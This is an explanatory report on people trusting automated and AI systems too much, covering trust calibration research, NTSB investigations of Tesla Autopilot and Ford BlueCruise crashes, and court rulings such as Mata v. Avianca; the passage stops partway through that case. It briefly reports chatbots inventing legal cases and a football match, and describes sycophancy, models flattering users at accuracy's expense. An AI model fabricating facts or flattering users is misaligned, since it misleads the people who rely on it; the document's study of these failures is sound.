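# When Users Trusted AI Systems Too Much: Documented Failures and Their Design Causes

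## What it means to trust an AI system too much

People trust an AI system too much when they expect more of it than it can deliver and act on that expectation. Before a football match in Birmingham in November 2025, West Midlands Police helped to justify a ban on supporters of the visiting Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv with intelligence that mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham. That earlier match never took place. *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (The Guardian, 2026) reports that the chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told MPs that the force did not use AI, then admitted to them in January 2026 that the false information came from Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot.

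The problem is older than chatbots. Psychologists and engineers first studied it in cockpits, ships and factories, where automation took over work that people had done by hand, and most of the vocabulary comes from that research. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of the field, describes how the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. The review also describes the opposite error, in which paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

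### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be hurt if the system fails. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or handing it a task. A person's beliefs about a system shape their trust in it, and that trust shapes their intention to rely on it, which they can act on only as far as circumstances allow.

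Trust and reliance do not always go together. A pilot may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it, while a clerk with a deadline may doubt a chatbot's answer and paste it in anyway. Reliance also depends on self-confidence, and operators who are sure of their own skill but unsure of the machine tend to keep manual control. This is one reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how much they trust AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on the right advice.

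Overreliance means accepting output that is wrong, or delegating a task that the system cannot do well enough. Underreliance means rejecting output that is right, or refusing help that would have improved the result. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called these misuse and disuse. They traced much disuse to false alarms, which are hard to avoid when the danger is rare. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of 1,000, and an alarm sounds in every faulty hour and in 1% of the healthy ones. About ten of every eleven alarms will then be false, and operators will learn to ignore them. They used a third term, abuse, for designers and managers automating a job without regard for the people left to supervise it. Abuse can produce both misuse and disuse, so the cause does not always lie with the operator.

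Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. A user might expect a chatbot to be right about 80% of the time on any question, when it is right on 95% of questions about grammar and 40% of questions about case law. That estimate may be fair for the chatbot overall, but it leads the user to trust the chatbot far too much on case law. Lee and See say that such trust has poor resolution (big differences in capability produce small differences in trust) and low specificity (it applies to the whole system rather than to its separate functions). Chatbots make both faults likely because users type every kind of question into the same text box. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that this versatility can create an illusion of competence at everything.

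### Automation bias and automation complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence, including evidence that contradicts it. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that usually works. The two overlap, and some researchers would merge them, but they tend to accompany different mistakes. A person who follows a wrong instruction or accepts a false statement commits an error of commission, as the police did with the West Ham match. A person who misses a failure because no system pointed it out commits an error of omission, as the crew of the Royal Majesty did.

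The experiments that Lee and See collect point mostly to divided attention, rather than character, as the cause of complacency. People whose only task was to watch the automation caught almost all of its failures. People who had other work to do while monitoring a highly reliable system missed many more, and the result held with experienced pilots and with rarer faults. In another experiment, people who scored high on a questionnaire meant to measure complacency detected 53.4% of failures, while those who scored low detected only 18.7%, the opposite of what one would expect.

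Complacency can also reinforce itself. When a system has a good record, users check it less, so they see fewer of its failures and trust it more. But checking takes time, and Lee and See allow that reduced monitoring may sometimes be a sensible balance between the time spent and the chance of a failure. On this view, a user who relies reasonably on an imperfect system will still sometimes miss a failure.

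### When a bad outcome shows misplaced trust

A bad outcome does not prove that the trust behind it was misplaced. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) asks whether it was a mistake to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment went wrong. It also describes two loan applications with identical details, on which an AI gives the same advice, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by results, the lender was right to follow the advice in one case and wrong in the other, although the lender had no way to tell the applications apart.

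Fok and Weld would judge reliance by the user's strategy, and consider it appropriate to follow the AI when it can be expected to do better than the person would alone. If people get a task right 60% of the time and the AI gets it right 99.999% of the time, an unsure person should follow the AI, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. Researchers who tally errors would still count that occasion as overreliance, though it is little evidence of poor judgement by the user.

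This standard can be hard to apply outside a laboratory because it requires knowing both success rates, and people may not have measured either one on the task in question. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, add that wrongly following the AI is a more serious mistake the further the AI's success rate falls below the person's own.

For a documented case, three tests keep bad luck apart from misplaced trust:

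1. The system was less reliable on the task than the user supposed.
2. The user acted on its output or left the task to it.
3. A record, such as logs, documents or testimony, establishes both of these.

The police case clearly meets the second test, because the invented match went into the intelligence material. It is also unusually well documented. HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, told the Home Secretary that it had received about 200 documents and carried out 20 interviews. Commsrisk quotes the inspectorate's finding that an interviewee traced the false statement to a search with Copilot.

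The first test is harder to apply because it concerns what somebody believed. An officer who thought that Copilot might invent a football match would presumably have looked up the fixture, so the match's presence in the file is indirect evidence of too much trust, though haste would also explain it. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error behind decision* describes the decision as only partly informed by Copilot, so the error does not account for the whole ban. More evidence may emerge from the police watchdog's investigation of the force's officers, staff and former chief constable, which it wrote to MPs about in August 2026 in the IOPC's *Letter from the Independent Office for Police Conduct* (2026).

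### Where the trust comes from

Ibrahim and colleagues group the causes of overreliance by whether they lie in the model, the system built around it, or the user. The same grouping works for documented cases if the user category is widened to include the user's whole situation.

Some causes lie in the model, the trained software that generates the output. A language model can state something it has made up as fluently and confidently as a fact, so readers can't tell the two apart by tone. Models also tend to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so makes their answers less accurate, a tendency called sycophancy. A wrong answer is hardest to doubt when it confirms what the user already thought. Human-like cues, such as first-person speech and expressions of empathy, encourage people to attribute a person's competence and good intentions to software.

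Other causes lie in how a company designs its product. A product's name can overstate what the system does. Alerts can come too late, or so often that users stop noticing them. The system's output can take effect by default unless the user objects, and if nothing prompts a check, a false statement can end up in a court filing or a police file. Appearance can also affect trust. Lee and See cite research in which pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. They advised designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust", a goal that conflicts with the interests of a company whose sales depend on greater trust.

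Overtrust also depends on the user's situation. Time pressure makes it harder to check the system's output. Expertise makes checking possible, though a busy expert may do no better than a novice. In one study of a navigation aid that Lee and See describe, errors reduced trust more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one, who were less confident in their own ability to find the way.

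The remedy for trusting an AI system too much depends on the cause. Guo and colleagues point out that a person who overestimates the AI's accuracy may only need to know the true figure. A person who knows the figure but does not use it when judging each answer needs a reason to think, or a display that makes thinking easier. A single case seldom shows which cause was responsible, because confident wording, a missing check and a deadline usually occur together. Experiments can separate them by changing one feature at a time.

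### Two rates and a worked example

Researchers who want to compare designs need a number, and for overreliance on answers the natural one is a rate:

- Overreliance = wrong outputs that users followed / wrong outputs that they saw.
- Underreliance = right outputs that users rejected / right outputs that they saw.

Users can bring the overreliance rate to zero by rejecting every answer, or the underreliance rate to zero by accepting every answer. In a hypothetical case between these extremes, an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. When users reject an answer, they work out their own, which is right half the time. The company redesigns the product to make users more careful.

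| | First design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that users follow (of 80) | 76 | 68 |
| Wrong answers that users follow (of 20) | 14 | 8 |
| Answers that users reject | 10 | 24 |
| Rejected questions that users then get right | 5 | 12 |
| Overreliance | 70% | 40% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 15% |
| Final score | 81 | 80 |

Overreliance falls by 30 percentage points and the score gets slightly worse. The reason is in the 14 additional answers that users now reject. The AI was right on eight of those, or 57%, and the users are right on only half, so they have swapped a somewhat better source for a somewhat worse one. Users who could get more than 57% right alone would have gained from the same redesign. Lower overreliance alone is therefore not success. (Users who could spot every wrong answer, and only the wrong ones, would score 90, so neither design comes close to what the pairing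 could achieve.)

The score counts all errors equally, though some are often more harmful than others. The first design leaves 19 errors, 14 of them taken from the AI. The redesign leaves 20, but only eight come from the AI. If an error taken from the AI does even a fifth more harm than a user's own mistake, the redesign does less harm overall. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) makes this argument for medicine, where a community health worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training and her supervisors, while one who acts on an incorrect answer may give the wrong dose. In that setting, it makes sense to design against overreliance first, even if some useful advice is lost.

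Real studies are harder to compare than the two columns of the table. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported overreliance as a separate measure and only eight reported underreliance. Researchers also define overreliance differently. When a person starts with a wrong answer, receives wrong advice and stays wrong, some count it as overreliance and others leave the case out because the advice may have changed nothing. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) interprets several earlier experiments as showing less overreliance even though people were no better at telling right advice from wrong, a difference that a single rate would not show.

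*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) does report errors in both directions, for teams of people who answered questions with help from two AI systems. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI, and it misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they were initially right. The 1.7% excludes cases where the team was initially wrong, so it is not comparable with the 70% and 40% in the example. It is also an average, and the share of correct teams that gave up their answer rose above 10% when both AI systems gave the same wrong answer.

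## Crash investigations: drivers who stopped watching the road

Car crashes provide the most detailed evidence of how a product's design can lead people to trust it too much. A modern car records its speed, its warnings and sometimes where the driver is looking, and investigators can compare these records with the carmaker's instructions. Much of this evidence comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents.

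The crashes described here involved partial driving automation, which the standards body SAE International calls Level 2 on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road, notice whatever the system misses and take over at once. Tesla has sold such a system as Autopilot, and Ford sells one called BlueCruise. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways, but they must still watch the road.

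### Why a system that seldom fails is hard to watch

Level 2 automation takes over the part of driving that keeps people busy and leaves them to supervise, which they do badly. The laboratory findings on automation complacency apply here, but drivers also learn from their own trips. If a system met a hazard it could not handle once every 10,000 miles, a driver who covered 1,000 miles a month would go ten months, on average, between such hazards. Each uneventful trip makes looking away seem safer. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes drivers who come to trust a system on straight roads with little traffic and stop paying attention there, until they meet one of its limits.

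Rare hazards are also harder to see. The NTSB cites laboratory work in which people watched very short driving clips. When half of the clips contained a hazard, viewers judged them with 80% accuracy after less than half a second. When only 1% contained one, viewers missed 57% of the hazards that were sudden and obvious.

Drivers who look away from the road can still be slow to respond after they look back. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, which the NTSB also cites, a hazard appeared just after drivers returned their eyes to the road. Those who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took two seconds on average to respond and crashed more often, while those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds and never crashed. The participants were steering for themselves, so the study did not test automation directly, but it explains why a quick look up from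 a screen may not be enough.

### How the NTSB works

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes. It cannot make rules or order recalls, which are powers of the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The NTSB also does not assign legal blame, and federal law bars its reports from evidence in suits for damages. Its statements of probable cause can therefore include both a driver's mistake and a carmaker's design, as they often do for these crashes.

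The detail in these crash investigations comes from data the vehicles recorded. For the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Tesla supplied data on 53 variables covering the 42 hours before a crash. For one of the Ford crashes, investigators had a record, updated five times a second, of where the driver was looking. Police files and lawsuits about other AI products rarely contain such detailed data.

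But investigators need the manufacturer's help to read such data. No commercial tool could retrieve Tesla's records in 2016, and in 2024 Ford had to use a supplier's tool to decrypt its own. Records can also be missing. In one of the Ford crashes, the unit that should have stored the car's sensor data recorded nothing. Ford suggested that the car had lost electrical power, but the NTSB notes that its hazard lights were still flashing when the police arrived.

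### Tesla's Autopilot, 2016 to 2019

On 7 May 2016 a truck turned left across a highway near Williston, Florida, in front of a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and its driver died. The NTSB calculated that the two drivers had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. The Tesla driver neither braked nor steered away. The car did not brake either, because Tesla had designed its emergency braking for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for traffic crossing its path.

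Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. During that time, it detected the driver's hands on the wheel on seven occasions, for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed a message to hold the wheel seven times and went on to sound a chime six times. This is consistent with a driver who touched the wheel after a warning and then let go, and Tesla's design required little more. Above 45 mph, the first message appeared after one to five minutes without hands on the wheel, and the driver could restart the warning sequence as often as he liked by engaging with the wheel. At lower speeds, the message appeared only on sharp enough curves.

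His last recorded action came 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact, when he raised the cruise speed to 74 mph. With warning intervals of up to five minutes, he could go that long without touching anything or getting a warning, even if the speed change did not reset the timer. The NTSB does not report that it did, and mentions only the steering wheel as a way to restart the warning sequence.

Autopilot inferred attention from torque, the turning force that hands apply to a steering wheel. The NTSB called this a poor substitute for measuring attention, because driving is a visual task and a driver can touch the wheel without looking up. The measure can also wrongly count a driver as disengaged when he is watching the road with both hands off the wheel.

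Tesla also did not confine the system to the roads it was meant for. In the owner's manual, it told drivers to use Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, only on "highways and limited-access roads", and said elsewhere that this meant roads with entry and exit ramps. The highway at Williston had ordinary junctions, where trucks could turn across traffic, but Tesla's software classed it as a preferred road and would have allowed a cruise speed of up to 90 mph. The car had the map data to distinguish road types, so Tesla could have restricted Autosteer to the roads it recommended.

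The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed to the overreliance by letting the driver disengage for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. NHTSA had closed its investigation eight months earlier without finding a defect. The two conclusions are compatible because NHTSA found no case in which the systems had failed to perform as designed, while the NTSB examined what the design allowed a driver to do.

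Tesla shortened the time before warnings in a September 2016 software update. On preferred roads above 45 mph, the first warning now came after two minutes, or three if there was a vehicle ahead, and a driver who received three warnings temporarily lost the use of Autosteer. Tesla did not restrict Autopilot to particular roads. The NTSB asked six carmakers, including Tesla, to restrict where their systems could be used and to find a better way of sensing whether drivers were paying attention.

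Two crashes in California in 2018 showed that Tesla's Autopilot let drivers stop paying attention. In the first, in Culver City in January, a Model S ran into a fire engine parked on a freeway. No one was injured. Autopilot had been on for nearly 14 minutes before the impact and had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 51 seconds of that time. The NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's inattention and overreliance on Autopilot, to a design that let him disengage from driving, and to his use of the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

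In Mountain View in March, Autopilot steered a Model X out of its lane and into a barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver, who had been playing a game on his phone. In the last 19 minutes, the car had given him two visual warnings and one audible one, all more than 15 minutes before the crash. It detected his hands on the wheel for 34 of the last 60 seconds, but not for the final six. By Tesla's measure he was far more attentive than the driver at Williston, which shows that hands on the wheel were a poor indicator of attention. The NTSB named Autopilot's steering error and the driver's distraction and overreliance as causes, and ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor.

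On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 drove under a trailer in Delray Beach, Florida, much as the Model S had done at Williston. The road had 34 side roads and driveways along five miles. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the driver switched on Autosteer 9.9 seconds before the impact, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. He did not brake, and he died in the crash. The NTSB blamed the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It also listed as contributing factors a design that let drivers disengage from driving, Tesla's failure to limit where the system could be used, and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check such limits.

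The evidence of overreliance is weaker in this crash than in the Williston crash. The driver had his hands off the wheel for eight seconds, but that does not show where he was looking, and his wife had described him as vigilant when he used Autopilot. Security video shows that the truck began to cross no more than about four seconds before the crash, so even an attentive driver might have hit it, although he would probably have braked. The case against the design is stronger, because Autopilot was running at 69 mph on a road with many driveways, three years after the same kind of crash on the same kind of road.

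Tesla has answered such criticism by pointing out that it tells drivers to stay attentive, and the Model 3 manual did tell owners to keep their hands on the wheel "at all times" and be ready to act immediately. Christopher Hart, an NTSB board member, replied in a statement attached to the NTSB report on Williston that very few owners read the manual, and that those who do may forget it or test the car's limits anyway. A warning is also less persuasive to a driver who has let go of the wheel for minutes at a time, on hundreds of trips, without incident.

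### Two Ford crashes in 2024

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, hit stationary cars within nine days of each other, and three people died. The Mach-E has a camera on top of the steering column that follows the driver's eyes, which should overcome the main objection to using steering torque to monitor attention. Ford also confined hands-free driving to mapped highways, which it calls Blue Zones, as the NTSB had asked other carmakers to do. Consumer Reports and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) both rated BlueCruise favourably against its rivals.

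#### San Antonio: a timer that a glance could reset

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Mach-E travelling at almost 75 mph struck a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a Texas interstate, killing the Honda's driver. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. Shortly before the crash, another driver had changed lanes and avoided the Honda.

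The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. From the car's data, the NTSB worked out where he looked in the last five seconds:

| Where the driver looked | Duration |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

The driver spent four of the five seconds looking at the screen, yet the monitoring system classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. Ford had set it to warn drivers only after they looked away for five continuous seconds, and a look at the road as short as 0.2 seconds reset the timer. In principle, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and look up for 0.2 seconds, keeping their eyes off the road 96% of the time without ever hearing a warning.

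The system had warned the driver twice, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds. Both times he looked up, which ended the alert, and in the last five seconds he was looking mostly at the screen again. The NTSB added up the time he spent looking away and estimated that it came to 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The estimate is rough because he had looked away before those 30 seconds began.

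Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, has stricter requirements for its top ratings. The car must warn a driver whose eyes leave the road for more than three seconds, or for a total of ten seconds out of 30, and the count restarts only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds. It is unclear whether such a system would have given the San Antonio driver an extra warning, because he may have looked at the road for two seconds between the alerts, and the surviving data do not cover that time.

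The driver later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road". He declined an interview with the NTSB, which inferred overreliance from his glances, the two earlier warnings and signs that he knew the system well. He had bought the car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles. If the inference is right, he knew he was supposed to watch the road but had come to feel that he could mostly leave it to the car.

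#### Philadelphia: a phone in the line of sight

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Mach-E travelling at 72 mph hit two stationary cars in a 45 mph work zone on an interstate in Philadelphia. One car had broken down and the driver of the other had stopped to help. Both men died, one while standing in the road and the other while getting out of his car.

For the last five seconds before the crash, the monitoring system recorded the Ford driver as looking through the windscreen and rated her attentive with high confidence. Its camera took one still picture, two seconds before impact, which shows her facing forward with her eyes open and holding a dark, straight-edged object near the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB concluded that the object was probably a phone, although phone records show no call or text at that moment and investigators never gained access to the phone.

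Investigators tested the idea in another Mach-E, with a volunteer in the same position. He looked at markers on the windscreen, markers on the dashboard and a phone held at the top of the wheel. The system correctly classified his looks at the dashboard as off the road. When he looked at the phone, whether he held it upright or sideways, the system recorded that he was looking through the windscreen. The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it can measure the direction of his gaze but cannot detect an object between the top of the wheel and the glass.

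The driver had also been drinking. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, roughly twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment, and cannabis may have impaired her further. The automation's contribution is therefore harder to judge, since a driver who is drunk, speeding and looking at a phone may well crash in any car. The NTSB attributed her disengagement "at least partially" to overreliance, based on how she probably held the phone, which avoided warnings, and on a warning 26 seconds before the crash. It did not interview her and could not establish how well she knew BlueCruise.

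#### Braking and speed

Neither Ford braked for the stationary cars. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control ignores any vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. At long range, a bridge or a road sign can look like a stopped car to radar, and Ford judged that braking hard for a false alarm on a fast road would be dangerous. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system that acts only when radar and camera agree with high confidence. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, but with a confidence level of zero, and braking required a level of five.

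Ford did not mention the 65 mph cut-off in the owner's manual. Ford warned in the manual that the sensors might miss vehicles without tail lights at night and that cruise control is not a collision avoidance system, but it also stated that emergency braking works up to the car's top speed. The NTSB found this information "somewhat conflicting", though it did not list unfamiliarity with the system among the causes. Even a careful reader of the manual could have wrongly trusted the car to slow for a stopped vehicle at 70 mph.

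The investigation also criticised how much Ford left to the driver's choice. Drivers could switch off emergency braking and still use BlueCruise, although neither driver had done so. They could also turn off Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, which adjusts the car's speed to the limit, or set it to allow up to 20 mph above the limit. It must have been off in the Philadelphia crash, because it would have held the car to 65 mph. Even that would have been 20 mph too fast for the work zone, which BlueCruise treated like any other stretch of road. BlueCruise would run at up to 113 mph if the driver's hands were on the wheel.

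Lower speed would probably have made a large difference in Philadelphia. At 45 mph, an attentive driver would have had nearly eight seconds, instead of five, to see the stopped cars, unless another vehicle blocked the view. Emergency braking would also have been more likely to help.

#### What the NTSB blamed on drivers and on design

The statements of probable cause divide the responsibility as follows:

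| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Distraction, probably by the navigation screen, stemming from overreliance | Alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis; distraction, probably by a phone, stemming from overreliance and misuse; driving about 27 mph over the limit |
| Design | A system that could not detect and respond to the stopped car | Poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise, which permitted excessive speed |
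| Other | The Honda's position, possibly due to its driver's drinking | None named |

Neither statement mentions driver monitoring. The NTSB sharply criticises it in its findings, saying that the timer does not effectively reduce distraction and that the system would have let the Philadelphia driver use her phone without a warning. But it does not say that better monitoring would have prevented either crash. At Mountain View, by contrast, it had named ineffective monitoring as a contributing factor. For designers, the Ford findings are therefore good evidence of how a monitoring system can miss inattention, but weaker evidence that these gaps caused deaths.

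The report ends with six new recommendations:

- The Department of Transportation should issue guidelines for Level 2 systems. They should cover the joint use of safety features, designs that keep drivers engaged, ways to reduce complacency and misuse, and maximum speeds that match what a system can do.
- NHTSA should require new cars with Level 2 systems to notify the manufacturer automatically of serious crashes.
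- NHTSA should require those cars to record whether the system was on, what alerts it gave and whether it had faults.
- NHTSA should require driver monitoring that adds up short glances away from the road, tells a look at the road from a look at a phone held in front of it, and gives alerts soon enough to keep such glances short.
- Ford should make the same improvements to driver monitoring in its new vehicles.
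- Ford should require emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is in use in new vehicles, and should set speed tolerances that suit the road and the system's abilities.

None of these recommendations is binding, and earlier ones have fared poorly. In 2017 the NTSB asked the government to specify what data automated cars must record. It closed that request as unmet in 2026, a year after NHTSA dropped a plan to consider such a rule. SAE International never responded to a 2020 request to help develop standards for driver monitoring. The European Union has moved faster. Since July 2026 it has required all new cars to have a system that tracks the driver's gaze and warns of distraction.

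A US rule already adopted will make cars less dependent on the driver. From September 2029, most new cars must be able to avoid a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph and must at least begin braking at higher speeds, in the dark as well as by day. The NTSB calculated that if the Ford in the San Antonio crash had begun braking as far ahead as the rule requires of a car travelling at 62 mph, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph instead of about 74. By one study's estimate, the risk of serious or fatal injury is 76% at the higher speed and less than 1% at the lower. The rule does not specify how much a car must slow from 74 mph, so the calculation only illustrates the rule's possible effect.

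### Tesla's recall, the Benavides verdict and the name "Autopilot"

Regulators and courts have since examined the design faults that the NTSB identified in Autopilot. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because NHTSA had concluded that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings and further checks on the driver. NHTSA closed the underlying investigation in April 2024, after it found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse had apparently played a role. It immediately opened a second investigation into whether the update was adequate, because cars that had received it had also crashed. It also objected that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it.

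In October 2025, NHTSA opened another federal investigation, this time into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable Level 2 system. The agency had received reports of cars running red lights and driving into the wrong lane. These are system errors that can lead to crashes when the supervising driver does not correct them in time.

The best-known verdict concerns a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A Tesla driver with Autopilot engaged bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle that Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside. She was killed and he was badly injured. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held the driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, arguing that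 the driver alone was at fault because he had been speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control.

A crash that looks like overreliance may have another cause if the driver was pressing the accelerator. After a 2026 crash in Texas, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden the automated system this way. Someone who knew only that the system had been in use might have blamed misplaced trust in it, even though the driver was controlling the car's speed. In Key Largo, overreliance and driver override overlap as explanations, because a driver can override a system by accident and still expect it to prevent a crash. Separating the two requires both the vehicle's data and the driver's account.

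The name "Autopilot" has been in dispute for as long as the crashes. In his statement on Williston, included in the NTSB report, Hart said that airline pilots know how much work an autopilot leaves them, but that the public may conclude from the word "that they need not pay any attention to the driving task". California's Department of Motor Vehicles brought the matter before an administrative judge, who found Tesla's use of the name misleading. The department adopted that finding in December 2025 and threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state. By February 2026 Tesla had stopped using the name in its Californian marketing, and the department dropped the threat.

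Crash investigations cannot isolate the effect of a system's name, because every Tesla driver in them had bought a car whose system had the same name. An IIHS survey of owners, cited by the NTSB, comes a little closer because it covered three manufacturers. The share of owners who were comfortable treating their Level 2 system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% across the manufacturers, and those who were more comfortable also reported doing more things other than driving. But the systems differed in many ways besides their names, and people who want to do other things while driving may choose particular cars.

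Steering design may matter as much as names or warnings, because smoother steering can be riskier if the driver still has to supervise it. The NTSB describes systems that share the steering with the driver and hold the lane less precisely. Drivers can feel the imperfection and stay more engaged. Drivers engaged in other activities considerably more with one carmaker's newer system, which steered for longer without interruption than its older one.

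### Incomplete crash data

Crash investigations leave out the trips on which a driver looked up in time and the far larger number on which nothing happened. Four fatal crashes with distracted drivers therefore cannot show whether most people supervise the system well, or whether hardly anyone does and crashes are rare anyway.

Since 2021 NHTSA has required manufacturers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. By the end of 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439 such crashes and Ford 35. These counts can't be used to compare how dangerous the cars are, because the two companies learn of crashes differently. Tesla learns of most of its crashes from reports its cars send automatically. Ford's cars send the company some driving data, but not whether an airbag has gone off. Ford found out about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when an employee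 saw the driver's post on an owners' forum, and about the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called to ask about it. The NTSB concluded that the federal database probably does not reflect the full extent of such crashes or the factors behind them.

Studies that compare groups of cars are better suited to measuring risk. The IIHS compared older Nissan and BMW models that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar models that had only features such as emergency braking. After allowing for other differences, it found no reduction in crashes from Level 2 and concluded that these systems are mainly a convenience. This counts against claims that partial automation makes driving safer, but it does not show that the systems make driving more dangerous overall. The study also predates hands-free driving in cars like the Mach-E.

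Calculating a proper crash rate would require knowing how many miles people drive with these systems switched on. In 2017, the NTSB asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report that mileage. NHTSA never did, and the six recommendations of 2026 do not include the request.

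## Court rulings: invented citations and wrong answers

When a chatbot misleads someone, usually no public body gathers the evidence, so the fullest account tends to come from a court. After a fatal car crash, by contrast, investigators can often use the car's data to learn what the driver did and which warnings sounded. The best-documented disputes over AI output involve a New York lawyer who cited cases that ChatGPT had made up, an airline customer who got a wrong answer about refunds, and two German publishers whom Google's AI search summaries linked to scams.

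### What court records show and what they omit

Witnesses in court give their accounts under oath, and a judge can question them. The parties file the AI system's outputs as chat histories or screenshots, and the judge decides which version the evidence supports. These checks matter because a person who faces a penalty has a motive to exaggerate how much they trusted the system, since an honest mistake is a better defence than carelessness. In the New York case, the judge compared the lawyer's statements with each other and rejected some of them.

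But a ruling exists only if somebody noticed the error, took it to court and did not settle. Judges also describe a product only as far as the legal question requires, so the record omits most details of the interface. In the airline case, the tribunal decided who should pay without learning what kind of software the chatbot was.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the claim, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit. In his June 2023 ruling in *Mata v. Avianca*, federal judge P. Kevin Castel described how that argument came to rely on cases that did not exist.

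Schwartz had always practised in state courts. His firm had no account with Westlaw or LexisNexis, the big legal databases, and its subscription to a smaller service, Fastcase, gave him limited access to federal cases. He had never used ChatGPT but had heard about it from the press and his family, and he assumed it was "like a super search engine".

Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that a defendant's bankruptcy pauses the time limit. The reply described the law in general terms, noted that the answer depended on the country where the suit was filed, and concluded that bankruptcy does pause the limit, without citing any cases. Schwartz then asked for case law, then for specific holdings in federal cases, and then typed "show me more cases". He worded each request as if such cases existed and favoured his client. Castel wrote that the chatbot "complied by making them up".

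ChatGPT gave him summaries and excerpts, never a full decision. Schwartz found two of its cases on Fastcase. He also looked for the full text of *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which seemed to support his argument directly, and could not find it. He cited it anyway. (Castel thought that this search probably came before the filing, but noted that the testimony could also refer to a later date.)

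Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document under penalty of perjury on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had read it for flow and grammar but checked none of the cases. He was relying on Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, and nothing suggests he knew a chatbot was involved.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. In April, Castel ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions. LoDuca and Schwartz filed copies or excerpts of eight, but ChatGPT had made up six of them. On 25 May, after Castel had ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be punished, Schwartz admitted that the six had come from ChatGPT.

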